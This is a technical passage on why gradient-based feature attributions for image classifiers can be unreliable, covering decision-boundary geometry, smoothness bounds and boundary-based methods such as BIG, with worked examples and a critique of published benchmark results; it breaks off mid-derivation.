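# Smoothness of decision boundaries and the reliability of gradient-based feature attributions

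## Gradient attributions, decision boundaries and the meanings of smoothness

A feature attribution assigns each input feature of a machine-learning model a number meant to express how much that feature mattered to a particular output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, so the numbers form a picture the same size as the original image. Gradient attributions get these numbers by differentiating one of the classifier's outputs with respect to its inputs, which gives the rate at which that output changes as each pixel changes.

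Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made maps of this kind for deep image classifiers. They start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its output with a linear function whose weights are the output's derivatives with respect to the pixels. How well these derivatives measure importance then depends on how far from the image the approximation holds.

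*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows an image classifier's gradient map for the class "gazelle". The map is speckled, and its bright pixels only roughly match the regions a person would pick out. Those scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is right. Or the network's output may fluctuate rapidly by small amounts as the input changes, and the map may be recording what Smilkov and colleagues call "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives". To support the second explanation, they gradually added a little noise to one image and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives changed a great deal, even though every image along the way looked the same to a human and the model classified all of them correctly. Newer architectures have not removed the worry. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable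 Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), which reports experiments on eleven convolutional and transformer classifiers, still names irregular input gradients as the root cause of unstable maps.

A tiny ripple in a function can dominate its derivative. As a toy example, let the sign of $s(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ set the class. On a plot, $s$ looks like a straight line, but its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, swings between −9 and 11. The derivative is about 6.6 at $x = 1$ and about −8.9 at $x = 1.002$, although the ripple doesn't affect the class at either point, since it can flip the sign of $s$ only within 0.01 of zero. Both derivatives are correct, but they are of little use to someone who wants to know why the class came out positive. The effect is general because the derivative of a wave grows with the wave's frequency as well as its height. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based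 Explanation Methods* (2025) states as a theorem that taking the gradient amplifies high-frequency features.

### Scores, probabilities and the decision boundary

A classifier computes a number for each class, its score. In a neural network the last layer produces scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ known as logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

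$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. The boundary between the predicted class $a$ and a rival class $b$ is where the logit difference $f = z_a - z_b$ equals zero and no other class has a higher logit. At any boundary point where the gradient of $f$ is nonzero, the gradient points along the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

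Gradient attributions depend on which of these quantities one differentiates. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels from the softmax. But it adds $\nabla g$ to the gradient of every logit, and $g$ can be anything. So two networks with identical probabilities on every input can have completely different attribution maps if the maps come from a single logit.

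Probabilities have a different drawback. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the derivative of the softmax, which can be rearranged as

$$\nabla y_c = y_c \sum_i y_i\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_i).$$

With two classes this is $y_a(1 - y_a)\,\nabla f$. The factor $y_a(1 - y_a)$ is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.001 when the predicted probability is 99.9%, so the gradient shrinks as confidence grows. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities in general, but logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. The logit difference avoids both problems because $g$ cancels in the subtraction and the result is not passed through a softmax. It is also the quantity whose zero set contains the boundary. From here on, $f$ denotes a logit difference unless the text names another score.

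### Three ways to turn a gradient into an attribution

The saliency map is the plain gradient,

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest across the colour channels of each pixel, while other authors keep the sign.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that for linear models this is the exact contribution of each pixel. Smilkov and colleagues illustrate a side effect with a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball's pixels always get zero attribution, however much the classifier depends on them.

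Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a second input for comparison, the baseline $x'$. For images this is often a black picture. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

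The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the integrands, summed over features, are the rate at which $f$ changes along the line. In practice, a sum over between 20 and 300 points approximates the integral.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature receives ½, but with the baseline $(1, 0)$, the second feature receives the full attribution because only it changed. Both results are valid because they compare the point with different baselines.

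### A linear classifier worked through

Let $f = 3x_1 + x_2 - 4$, with the predicted class given by the sign of $f$. At the input $(2, 1)$ the score is 3, so the prediction is positive. The gradient, which serves as the saliency map, is $(3, 1)$ at every input and is perpendicular to the decision boundary, the line $3x_1 + x_2 = 4$. Dividing the score by the length of the gradient gives the distance from $(2, 1)$ to the boundary, $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$. Moving that distance against the gradient leads to the nearest boundary point, $(1.1, 0.7)$.

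Gradient times input gives $(6, 1)$. Integrated Gradients gives the same vector from the baseline $(0, 0)$, and its entries add up to 7, the difference between the scores at the input (3) and the baseline (−4). From the baseline $(1.1, 0.7)$, which lies on the boundary, Integrated Gradients gives $(2.7, 0.3)$, which adds up to the input's score of 3. These vectors point in different directions from $(3, 1)$ because the methods multiply the gradient by feature values or distances from the baseline, but the gradient is the same in each. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) starts from the linear case and argues that the boundary normal is the only vector that faithfully explains a linear classifier's decision.

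The gradient of a single logit can change even when the predicted probabilities do not. Suppose the positive class has the logit $3x_1 + x_2 - 4$ and the negative class has the logit 0. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits leaves every probability unchanged, and the gradient of the logit difference is still $(3, 1)$. But the gradient of the positive logit changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 6)$, so the second feature appears to have twice the weight of the first instead of a third.

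### Bends, Hessians and the gradient Lipschitz constant

Deep networks are nonlinear because of the functions they apply between layers. The usual choice for image models has long been the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A network of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into flat-sided regions. The gradient is constant inside each region and generally jumps at the border between two regions.

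Softplus is a smooth substitute for the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_b(x) = \frac{1}{b}\log\left(1 + e^{bx}\right)$$

A larger $b$ makes the bend sharper. The gap between the two functions is widest at zero, where it is $0.69/b$, and the second derivative of softplus also peaks there, with a value of $b/4$. With $b = 10$, softplus stays within 0.07 of the ReLU and its slope changes by at most 2.5 per unit of input. As $b$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the bend narrows toward a single point.

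For a function of many inputs, the second derivatives form a matrix called the input Hessian, with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. A small step $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. For a ReLU network, the Hessian can mislead because it is zero at almost every point, and the gradient changes only at the borders between linear regions. Dombrowski and colleagues needed nonzero second derivatives to optimise over gradients, so they replaced ReLU with softplus.

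The gradient Lipschitz constant measures the same thing over a distance. It is the smallest $L$ such that

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

for all pairs of points in a stated region. Where the Hessian exists throughout a convex region, $L$ is the largest stretching factor of the Hessian found there. Where the gradient jumps, no finite $L$ will do. The linear classifier has $L = 0$, while the rippled line from the start has $L = 10{,}000$, even though its slope never exceeds 11. Myana and colleagues assume a finite $L$ over the whole input space for their theorem and concede that its value is generally intractable for deep networks.

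The constant is what turns a gradient at one point into a statement about other points. If $L$ holds along the step, then

$$\big|f(x + \delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\big| \le \tfrac{L}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

so the linear approximation behind the saliency map is good for steps short enough to keep the right-hand side small. Without any such bound the gradient is compatible with nearly anything a short way off. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this precise. They start with the functions a model might be, discard those that disagree with its prediction at one input, then discard those that disagree with the explanation as well, and ask whether the second step left a simpler collection (by Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a collection of functions can fit random labels). If every differentiable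 function is in the running, the gradient does not help at all. It helps once one knows that the function has small gradients and small curvature.

### Three properties called smoothness

Authors use "smooth" for at least three properties of a classifier, and an argument that establishes one may not support the others.

One meaning of smoothness is a smooth decision boundary, whose normal turns slowly as one moves along it. Another is that all the surfaces of equal score are smooth. Dombrowski and colleagues stress that the gradient is perpendicular to the surface of equal score through the input, so their question of how fast a gradient map can turn along such a surface is a question about the surface's curvature. The decision boundary is the surface at level zero, and the surface through the input can be curved even when the boundary is straight. A third meaning is that the gradient of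 the score changes slowly, in length as well as direction, which is what a small $L$ means.

Even a model with a single unit can have smooth surfaces of equal score and a gradient that changes quickly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) considers a model of the form $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, with gradient $H'(w^\top x)\,w$. Every surface of equal score is flat and the gradient always lies along $w$, but its length can vary quickly. The gradient's Lipschitz constant is $\max|H''| \cdot \|w\|^2$, which is $2.5 \times 10 = 25$ for softplus at $b = 10$ with the weights and offset of the linear example. Across the bend, the gradient goes from 5% to 95% of its full length within a distance of 0.19. A map of relative importance would not change, but a map of absolute magnitudes would go from nearly black to nearly full brightness.

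A function can also have a slowly changing gradient but sharply curved surfaces of equal score. The gradient of $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ changes at a rate of only 2 per unit, but its surfaces of equal score are circles, which curve without limit near the origin. In general, if the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, the surfaces bend at a rate of at most $L$ divided by the length of the gradient. A small $L$ therefore guarantees smooth surfaces only where the gradient is not close to zero. In the linear classifier, the boundary and the other surfaces of equal score are parallel lines, and the gradient is constant. All three kinds of smoothness always hold there, so intuitions from linear models are a poor guide to which kind one needs.

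### Two kinds of flatness

"Flat" is equally ambiguous. It can refer to a locally linear score, whose gradient hardly changes within a stated distance of the input, which makes a gradient attribution more reliable. It can also refer to a saturated score, whose gradient is close to zero although a larger change to the input would alter the score, and this can make the attribution misleading. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, use "locally flat" for saturation.

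Sundararajan and colleagues give an example that is flat in both senses: $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the saliency map gives the only feature no credit for raising the score from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the full increase of 1 to the feature, because half of the path runs over the slope. Yet the function is exactly linear within a distance of 1 from the input, and changing $x$ within that distance does not change the score. Local linearity is useful when it extends as far as the decision boundary. If the class changes where $F = 0.5$, the boundary is at $x = 0.5$, which is 1.5 units from the input and outside the linear region.

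Saturation can also come from the softmax alone. At $(5, 1)$, the linear classifier above has a logit difference of 12 and a probability of 0.999994. The gradient of the logit difference is still $(3, 1)$, but the gradient of the probability is about six millionths as large.

The outputs of real networks also have flat stretches. Myana and colleagues averaged the output over 100 ImageNet photographs along the path from a baseline to the input, and found that it was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then plateaued. They report that gradient spikes are noisier on the flat parts. Integrating along a path therefore deals with saturation but also adds noise from places where the score hardly changes.

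### What a reader may want from an attribution

An attribution is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Stability is the easiest property to obtain, because an attribution of $(1, 1)$ for every input of every model has it. More sensible ways to obtain it include averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input and adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed, within a set limit, to raise the loss as much as possible.

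An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness may conflict with stability. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, observe that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. When a network relies on individual pixels, a speckled map is the faithful one, and a method that removes the speckle by substituting a smoother surrogate model describes the surrogate instead of the network. We therefore cannot tell from the speckle alone whether the gazelle map is wrong.

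Many readers instead want the map to show features that are informative about the class in the data, such as the animal's horns. (Günther and colleagues use "informative" differently, to describe what an explanation reveals about the function.) Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show how a faithful map can fail to do this. They built a dataset in which objects both at the centre and at the edge of the image were meant to determine the label, and trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on it. The network had learned to use only the objects at the edge. A faithful attribution for that network has to leave the centre blank, so it would score lower when judged against the features built into the data.

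## When the gradient points to the nearest decision boundary

The gradient of a linear classifier is perpendicular to its decision boundary at every input. In a ReLU network, this holds only within each linear region, and the nearest part of the boundary may lie in a different region from the input.

### A boundary made of flat pieces

A ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes, one for each on-off pattern of its ReLUs (a ReLU is on when its own input is positive and off otherwise). Within each polytope, the network computes a single linear function, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Crossing a side of the polytope switches a ReLU on or off.

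Inside a polytope the gradient is $w$, and any piece of the decision boundary there is flat and perpendicular to $w$. The whole boundary consists of such pieces, joined where polytopes meet. But the plane $w \cdot x + b = 0$ may miss the polytope. The gradient is then perpendicular to the boundary the network would have if the same linear function continued outside the polytope, and the network may have no actual boundary there. Wang and colleagues see a sign of this in attacks on classifiers. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each usually beat the single-step fast gradient sign method. If the first gradient already led to the nearest boundary, recomputing it would gain little.

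### An example with one kink

Take a classifier with two features and a single ReLU, with the class given by the sign of

$$f(x) = x_1 + 2 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1).$$

The line $x_2 = 1$ separates two polytopes. Below it, $f = x_1 + 2$, the gradient is $(1, 0)$, and the decision boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = -2$. Above it, $f = x_1 - 4x_2 + 6$, the gradient is $(1, -4)$, and the boundary is the slanted line $x_1 = 4x_2 - 6$. The two pieces of the boundary meet at $(-2, 1)$.

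At the input $(0, 0.9)$ the score is 2 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so feature 2 seems irrelevant. Dividing the score by the length of the gradient puts the boundary at a distance of 2, at $(-2, 0.9)$. That is a real boundary point, but the slanted piece is much closer. Its distance from the input is

$$\frac{|0 - 4(0.9) + 6|}{\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2}} = \frac{2.4}{4.12} \approx 0.58,$$

and the nearest point on it is $(-0.14, 1.46)$. The normal there has the direction $(0.24, -0.97)$, 76 degrees away from the gradient, so feature 2 dominates. Changing one feature at a time gives the same picture: raising $x_2$ by 0.6 flips the class, while $x_1$ has to fall by 2.

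The input $(-1.5, 0)$ has the same gradient, $(1, 0)$, but there it does point to the nearest boundary, because the vertical piece is 0.5 away and the slanted one about 1.1. The two saliency maps are identical, so a reader can't tell from the maps alone which one points to the nearest boundary.

At $(-4, 1.2)$ the gradient points to an extension of the boundary. The score there is −2.8, and the linear function of the upper polytope reaches zero 0.68 away, at $(-3.84, 0.54)$. But that point lies in the lower polytope and its actual score is −1.84, so the class has not changed. The nearest point on the actual boundary is the corner at $(-2, 1)$, 2.01 away.

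### Proposition 1 and a bound on the angle

Wang and colleagues give a condition under which the saliency map must be close to the boundary normal. They call an attribution $g$ $(\lambda, \delta)$-locally robust at $x$ if

$$\|g(x') - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x' - x\|$$

for every $x'$ within a distance $\delta$ of $x$. Their Proposition 1 supposes that the saliency map has this property and that the nearest boundary point $x'$ is no further than $\delta$ away. If $n$ is the normal at $x'$, then $\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$.

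The proof applies the definition to one particular $x'$, the boundary point. It takes $n$ to be the gradient there, without scaling it to length one, so $n = g(x')$. The proposition therefore adds no information about networks. A substantive result would require showing that $\lambda$ is small.

In the kinked example, the bound is large. The kink is 0.1 above the input $(0, 0.9)$, and just beyond it the gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -4)$, a difference of 4. So $\lambda$ must be at least $4/0.1 = 40$, and the bound is $40 \times 0.58 \approx 23$, although the true difference is 4. Since the gradient at the input has length 1, a vector within 23 of it can point in any direction. Moving the input to $(0, 0.99)$ raises the bound to about 198, but the true difference is still 4.

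A bound on the angle is more useful, since the relative importance of features depends on the direction of the gradient and not on its length. Let $x^*$ be the nearest boundary point to $x$, at distance $r$, and let $f$ be the logit difference between the two classes that meet there. Suppose the gradient of $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ on the segment from $x$ to $x^*$. Write $g = \nabla f(x)$ and $n = \nabla f(x^*)$, with $\theta$ the angle between them. By the definition of $L$, $\|g - n\| \le Lr$. The shortest distance from the tip of $g$ to the line through $n$ is $\|g\|\sin\theta$. The tip of $n$ lies on that line, so it can't be any closer than this, and

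$$\sin\theta \le \frac{L\,r}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

When the right-hand side is below 1, $n$ also has a positive component along $g$, so $\theta$ is below 90 degrees and the bound on its sine gives a maximum angle. With $L = 0.5$, $r = 1$ and a gradient of length 2, the right-hand side is 0.25 and the angle is at most 14.5 degrees. At $r = 2$ the maximum is 30 degrees, and for $r \geq 4$ the bound allows any direction.

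The same smoothness constant $L$ may barely affect whether the gradient points to the nearest boundary when the input is close to it, but make the direction unreliable when the input is far away or its gradient is short. The ratio also doesn't depend on the units of the score. Multiplying all logits by 10 multiplies both $L$ and the gradient by 10, so this bound doesn't change, while the bound in Proposition 1 grows tenfold.

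In the formula, an upper bound $R$ can replace the exact distance $r$ from $x$ to the boundary, as long as $L$ holds everywhere within $R$ of $x$. The distance from $x$ to any input with a different predicted class is such a bound. Getting a trustworthy $L$ for a deep network is harder.

### Attributions computed from the boundary

The gradient at the input may point to the wrong piece of the decision boundary, but an explanation can instead be computed at the nearest piece. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) does this without needing the network's gradients. Its method draws lines from the input to training examples, uses bisection to find where each line crosses the boundary, and keeps the nearest crossing. It then samples points around that crossing, labels them with the classifier, and fits a linear model to them. The normal vector of the linear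 model's boundary is the explanation.

The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) of Wang and colleagues searches in all directions instead of only toward training examples. It finds the nearest input $x'$ at which the predicted class changes, then takes the gradient of the original class's logit at $x'$. This gradient need not be perpendicular to the boundary, although the gradient of the difference between the two classes' logits is. In the kinked example, which has only one score, BSM gives $(1, -4)$.

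A single boundary piece may poorly summarize a surface with very many pieces, so Wang and colleagues also propose boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), which is ordinary Integrated Gradients with $x'$ as the baseline. Each polytope on the line from $x'$ to $x$ contributes its gradient, weighted by the length of the line inside it. In practice, they evaluate the gradient at 20 points along the line.

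The line from $(-0.14, 1.46)$ to the input $(0, 0.9)$ has 82% of its length above the kink, where the gradient is $(1, -4)$, and 18% below it, where the gradient is $(1, 0)$. The average gradient is $(1, -3.29)$. Multiplying it by the change in each feature, $(0.14, -0.56)$, gives attributions of $(0.14, 1.86)$, which sum to the score of 2. Feature 2 receives 93% of the total, and its attribution is positive because the low value of $x_2$ keeps the score high. Integrated Gradients from the usual baseline $(0, 0)$ gives zero for both features, since the score is 2 along the whole path.

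BIG has a side effect that matters for the experiments below. The line from the nearest boundary point to the input runs along the normal. If a logit difference is linear over that distance, each feature's attribution is therefore its entry in the unit normal multiplied by itself, times the score:

$$\mathrm{BIG}_i = f(x)\,\hat n_i^{\,2}.$$

For example, the linear classifier with gradient $(3, 1)$ and score 3 had an attribution from the boundary of $(2.7, 0.3)$. The ratio of these entries is 9 to 1, the square of the gradient's 3 to 1. Squaring makes every entry positive and exaggerates the large ones, so a BIG map would look cleaner than a gradient map even if both contained the same information.

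### Searching for the nearest boundary

Finding the nearest boundary point within one polytope is an easy convex problem. But a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, and every known exact method has to check exponentially many of them in the worst case. Wang and colleagues note that an exact search amounts to certifying that no change within a given radius can alter the prediction, a problem they cite as NP-hard for piecewise-linear models.

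They approximate the search with three adversarial attacks and keep the closest input that changes the class. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps that raise the loss and pulls the result back whenever it leaves a ball of fixed radius around the original input. They run it with several radii. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance from the original input together with a penalty for keeping the original class. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

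The attacks often fail to find a boundary. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs, the attacks changed the predicted class for 72.1% of images with a standard network and 74.1% with the robust model they study most. When all the attacks fail, the procedure returns the last point that PGD reached, so for more than a quarter of the images the "boundary" gradient comes from a point where the class has not changed. The attacks can also stop far from the nearest boundary. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, adding the Carlini–Wagner attack to PGD cut the average distance from the image to the point found from 0.412 to 0.120.

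The distances are tiny. The average for the standard ImageNet network was 0.548, for images with about 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, that changes each value by about a third of one grey level out of 255, which is too little to see. The nearest boundary of a standard network does describe the network's decision, but it may have little to do with what a person would count as the difference between two classes.

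### Did robust training align the gradient with the boundary?

In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested whether gradients match boundary normals more closely in robust models. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 5,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 1,500 from ImageNet. For each image, they measured the Euclidean distance between the saliency map and the boundary-based saliency map (BSM).

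On ImageNet, the average distance fell from 8.48 in the standard model to 0.41 in a model adversarially trained against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3. In two models trained against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel, the average distances were 2.25 and 1.61. On CIFAR-10, the distance fell from 59.96 to 1.23. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust training aligns the gradient with the boundary normal.

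These distances are not corrected for gradient length, which weakens the conclusion considerably. Dividing all the logits of the standard ImageNet model by 20 would reduce its distance from 8.48 to 0.42 without moving the boundary or changing the direction of any gradient. Robust models tend to have shorter gradients. Their boundaries are further from the input (2.617 on average in the Euclidean-trained model, against 0.548 in the standard one), so if the two models had equal logit differences at the input, the average slope toward the boundary would be 4.8 times smaller in the robust model. That would account for part of the twenty-fold drop. Without the angles or the gradient lengths, it is impossible to tell how much of the rest reflects better alignment.

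They also compared Integrated Gradients from a fixed baseline with BIG, and the distance between the two fell from 17.07 to 0.69. This distance is harder still to interpret as a measure of alignment, because Integrated Gradients from the origin and from the boundary were 3.4 apart even in the linear classifier, where the gradient matches the boundary normal exactly.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) located boundary points around CIFAR-10 test images and computed how sharply the boundary curves there, a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it, and the training method mattered far more than the architecture or the accuracy. This supports the geometric half of the argument, that robust models have smoother boundaries. It doesn't show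 whether the gradient at the image is aligned with the boundary's normal, because that also depends on how the score changes between the image and the boundary.

They also looked for boundary points in directions perpendicular to all those already found. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly over 50 such directions. If the boundary were a single flat surface, moving perpendicular to its normal would never reach it, so these crossings must lie on parts of the boundary with different normals. Dozens of these crossings are almost as close as the nearest one, which is a problem for any explanation built on one normal. BIG captures more of the local geometry than BSM does, but only along one line.

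### Do boundary attributions find the object?

Wang and colleagues then asked whether the maps highlight the object in the picture. ImageNet supplies bounding boxes, rectangles that people drew around the labelled object, and they scored each map against the box in four ways:

- Localisation is the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attribution, divided by the area that the two cover together.
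- Energy is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- Positive percentage is the share of the attribution inside the box, counted by absolute size, that is positive.
- Concentration rewards attribution inside the box that lies close to the map's centre of mass.

Each cell gives the average for the standard model, then for the Euclidean-trained robust one. Higher is better.

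| Method | Localisation | Energy | Positive percentage | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 4.35 / 5.03 |
| BSM | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.88 / 4.12 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 4.01 / 4.32 |
| Saliency map | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.92 / 4.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 3.94 / 4.25 |
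| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 4.06 / 4.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 4.37 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 3.93 / 4.34 |

Adversarial Gradient Integration adds up gradients along the curved path of a PGD attack. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels.

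BIG has the best score in every column except energy on the standard model, where SmoothGrad is ahead by 0.01. But BSM does no better than the plain gradient. On the standard model, the two agree to two decimals on three scores, and BSM is slightly behind on the fourth. If standard gradients looked bad because they missed the normal to the nearest boundary, BSM should have done better, since it supplies that normal. Wang and colleagues reply that one boundary piece is too little and that BIG works because it uses more of them. The failed searches may also have hurt BSM's scores.

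Much of BIG's lead may come from scoring that rewards positive signs. If the boxes filled half of the image on average, a map that assigned signs to pixels at random would score 0.33 on localisation and 0.50 on both energy and positive percentage, close to the scores of the saliency map and BSM on the standard model. (One half is a guess, because Wang and colleagues only required boxes to cover less than 80% of the image.) A map that was uniformly positive would score 0.50 on localisation and 1.00 on positive percentage, beating BIG on both without showing which pixels matter. BIG behaves roughly like a squared gradient, which is never negative, so it was bound to do well on such a score. The square of the plain gradient would have been a fair control, but the comparison doesn't include it.

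Energy is harder to inflate by assigning positive attributions everywhere, and the robust model clearly improves it, from 0.47 to 0.60 for the saliency map and from 0.54 to 0.74 for BIG. But these scores come from different models, so the gain could mean that the gradients are better aligned or that the robust model relies more on the object.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the test with PGD as the only attack. For the robust model, the boundary points it found were further away (2.870 instead of 2.617), but the BIG scores stayed level or rose slightly. Finding closer boundary points evidently doesn't explain why the maps scored well. Wang and colleagues suggest that PGD's gradients are more informative in a robust model.

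Within the standard model, images whose saliency maps were closer to BSM tended to have better localisation and energy scores, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. Multiplying a map by a constant changes neither score, so the link doesn't follow automatically from gradient size. The correlations for the other two scores were −0.19 and 0.07.

Bounding boxes are a poor ground truth for attributions. Wang and colleagues found many that missed relevant objects or included too much background, and even a perfect outline would show only where the object is, not whether the network uses it. A better check is to change the picture and see whether the prediction changes, which they did with a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that the network had labelled "Labrador retriever". Integrated Gradients from a black baseline attributed the label to the white dog, whereas BIG gave most weight to the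 black one. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", and removing the white dog left it unchanged. BIG was therefore right in this one example.

### Later boundary-based methods

Most later work still starts from the other side of the boundary but changes the route or the starting point. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces BIG's straight line with the path of the attack itself, which usually changes the class within 3 to 10 steps. At each step, it credits each pixel with the pixel's change multiplied by the average of the gradients before and after the step, reusing gradients the attack has already computed. With ResNet-50, it processed about 52 ImageNet images per second, compared with 0.37 for BIG.

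They judged the maps by insertion and deletion, which need no boxes. As *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) defines them, insertion keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with a reference image, while deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first. Each score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence, so a good map has high insertion and low deletion. For ResNet-50, the results of Zhu and colleagues were:

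| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.144 | 0.039 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| BIG | 0.291 | 0.049 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.370 | 0.038 |
| MFABA (better of two versions) | 0.324 | 0.057 |

BIG doubled the insertion score of the plain gradient but did worse on deletion, and MFABA had the worst deletion score. Both patterns also appear on the other two networks tested, Inception-v3 and VGG16. The claim of "more faithful" in the paper's full title is therefore based on insertion and a third, accuracy-based score. Adding the pixels that boundary methods rank highest restores much of the prediction, but removing them weakens it less than removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest.

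Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, look for a nearby baseline without aiming at the boundary. They take one step in the network's weights that raises its loss on the image, so that the network partly "unlearns" it. Then they search, at a fixed distance from the image, for an input on which the original network's output matches that of the altered network. They use this input as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. They stay close to the image partly because the error of approximating the integral by a sum grows with the curvature along the path and with the square of its length. They report that confidence rises more steadily along their paths than along the standard ones, with rank correlations of 0.97 against 0.69 on ResNet-18 and 0.89 against 0.71 on a vision transformer. Some of that improvement follows from the method itself, which picks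 a baseline at which the network is less confident.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that a baseline should be neutral and must therefore lie on the decision boundary. Their algorithm samples the boundary and picks the best sample for each input. They tested it only on synthetic data, where the search is far easier than it is for photographs.

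With many classes, a boundary point is not neutral in their sense, because it is only a tie between two classes, and the network may still assign a high total probability to dog breeds. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat a baseline from a chosen rival class as the right one for a counterfactual attribution. An attribution from the boundary between "Labrador retriever" and "English foxhound" can explain why the network scored one breed above the other, but it leaves out what the breeds have in common.

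## Why a smooth decision boundary is not enough

Adversarial training flattens the decision boundary, which consists only of the inputs where the logit difference $f$ is zero. A saliency map shows the gradient at the input being explained, where $f$ is not zero, and the shape of the boundary barely constrains that gradient.

Multiplying the earlier linear score $3x_1 + x_2 - 4$ by $1 + 0.5\sin(40x_2)$ never changes its sign, because this factor always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Every input therefore keeps its class, and the boundary is still the same straight line. But the gradient at $(2, 1)$ changes from $(3, 1)$ to about $(4.1, -38.6)$, so feature 2 now looks about nine times as important as feature 1 and seems to count against the predicted class. At $(2, 1.08)$ the gradient is about $(1.9, 44.3)$, and feature 2 seems to count strongly in favour of that class.

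The product rule explains the change. For a positive factor $m$,

$$\nabla(mf) = m\,\nabla f + f\,\nabla m.$$

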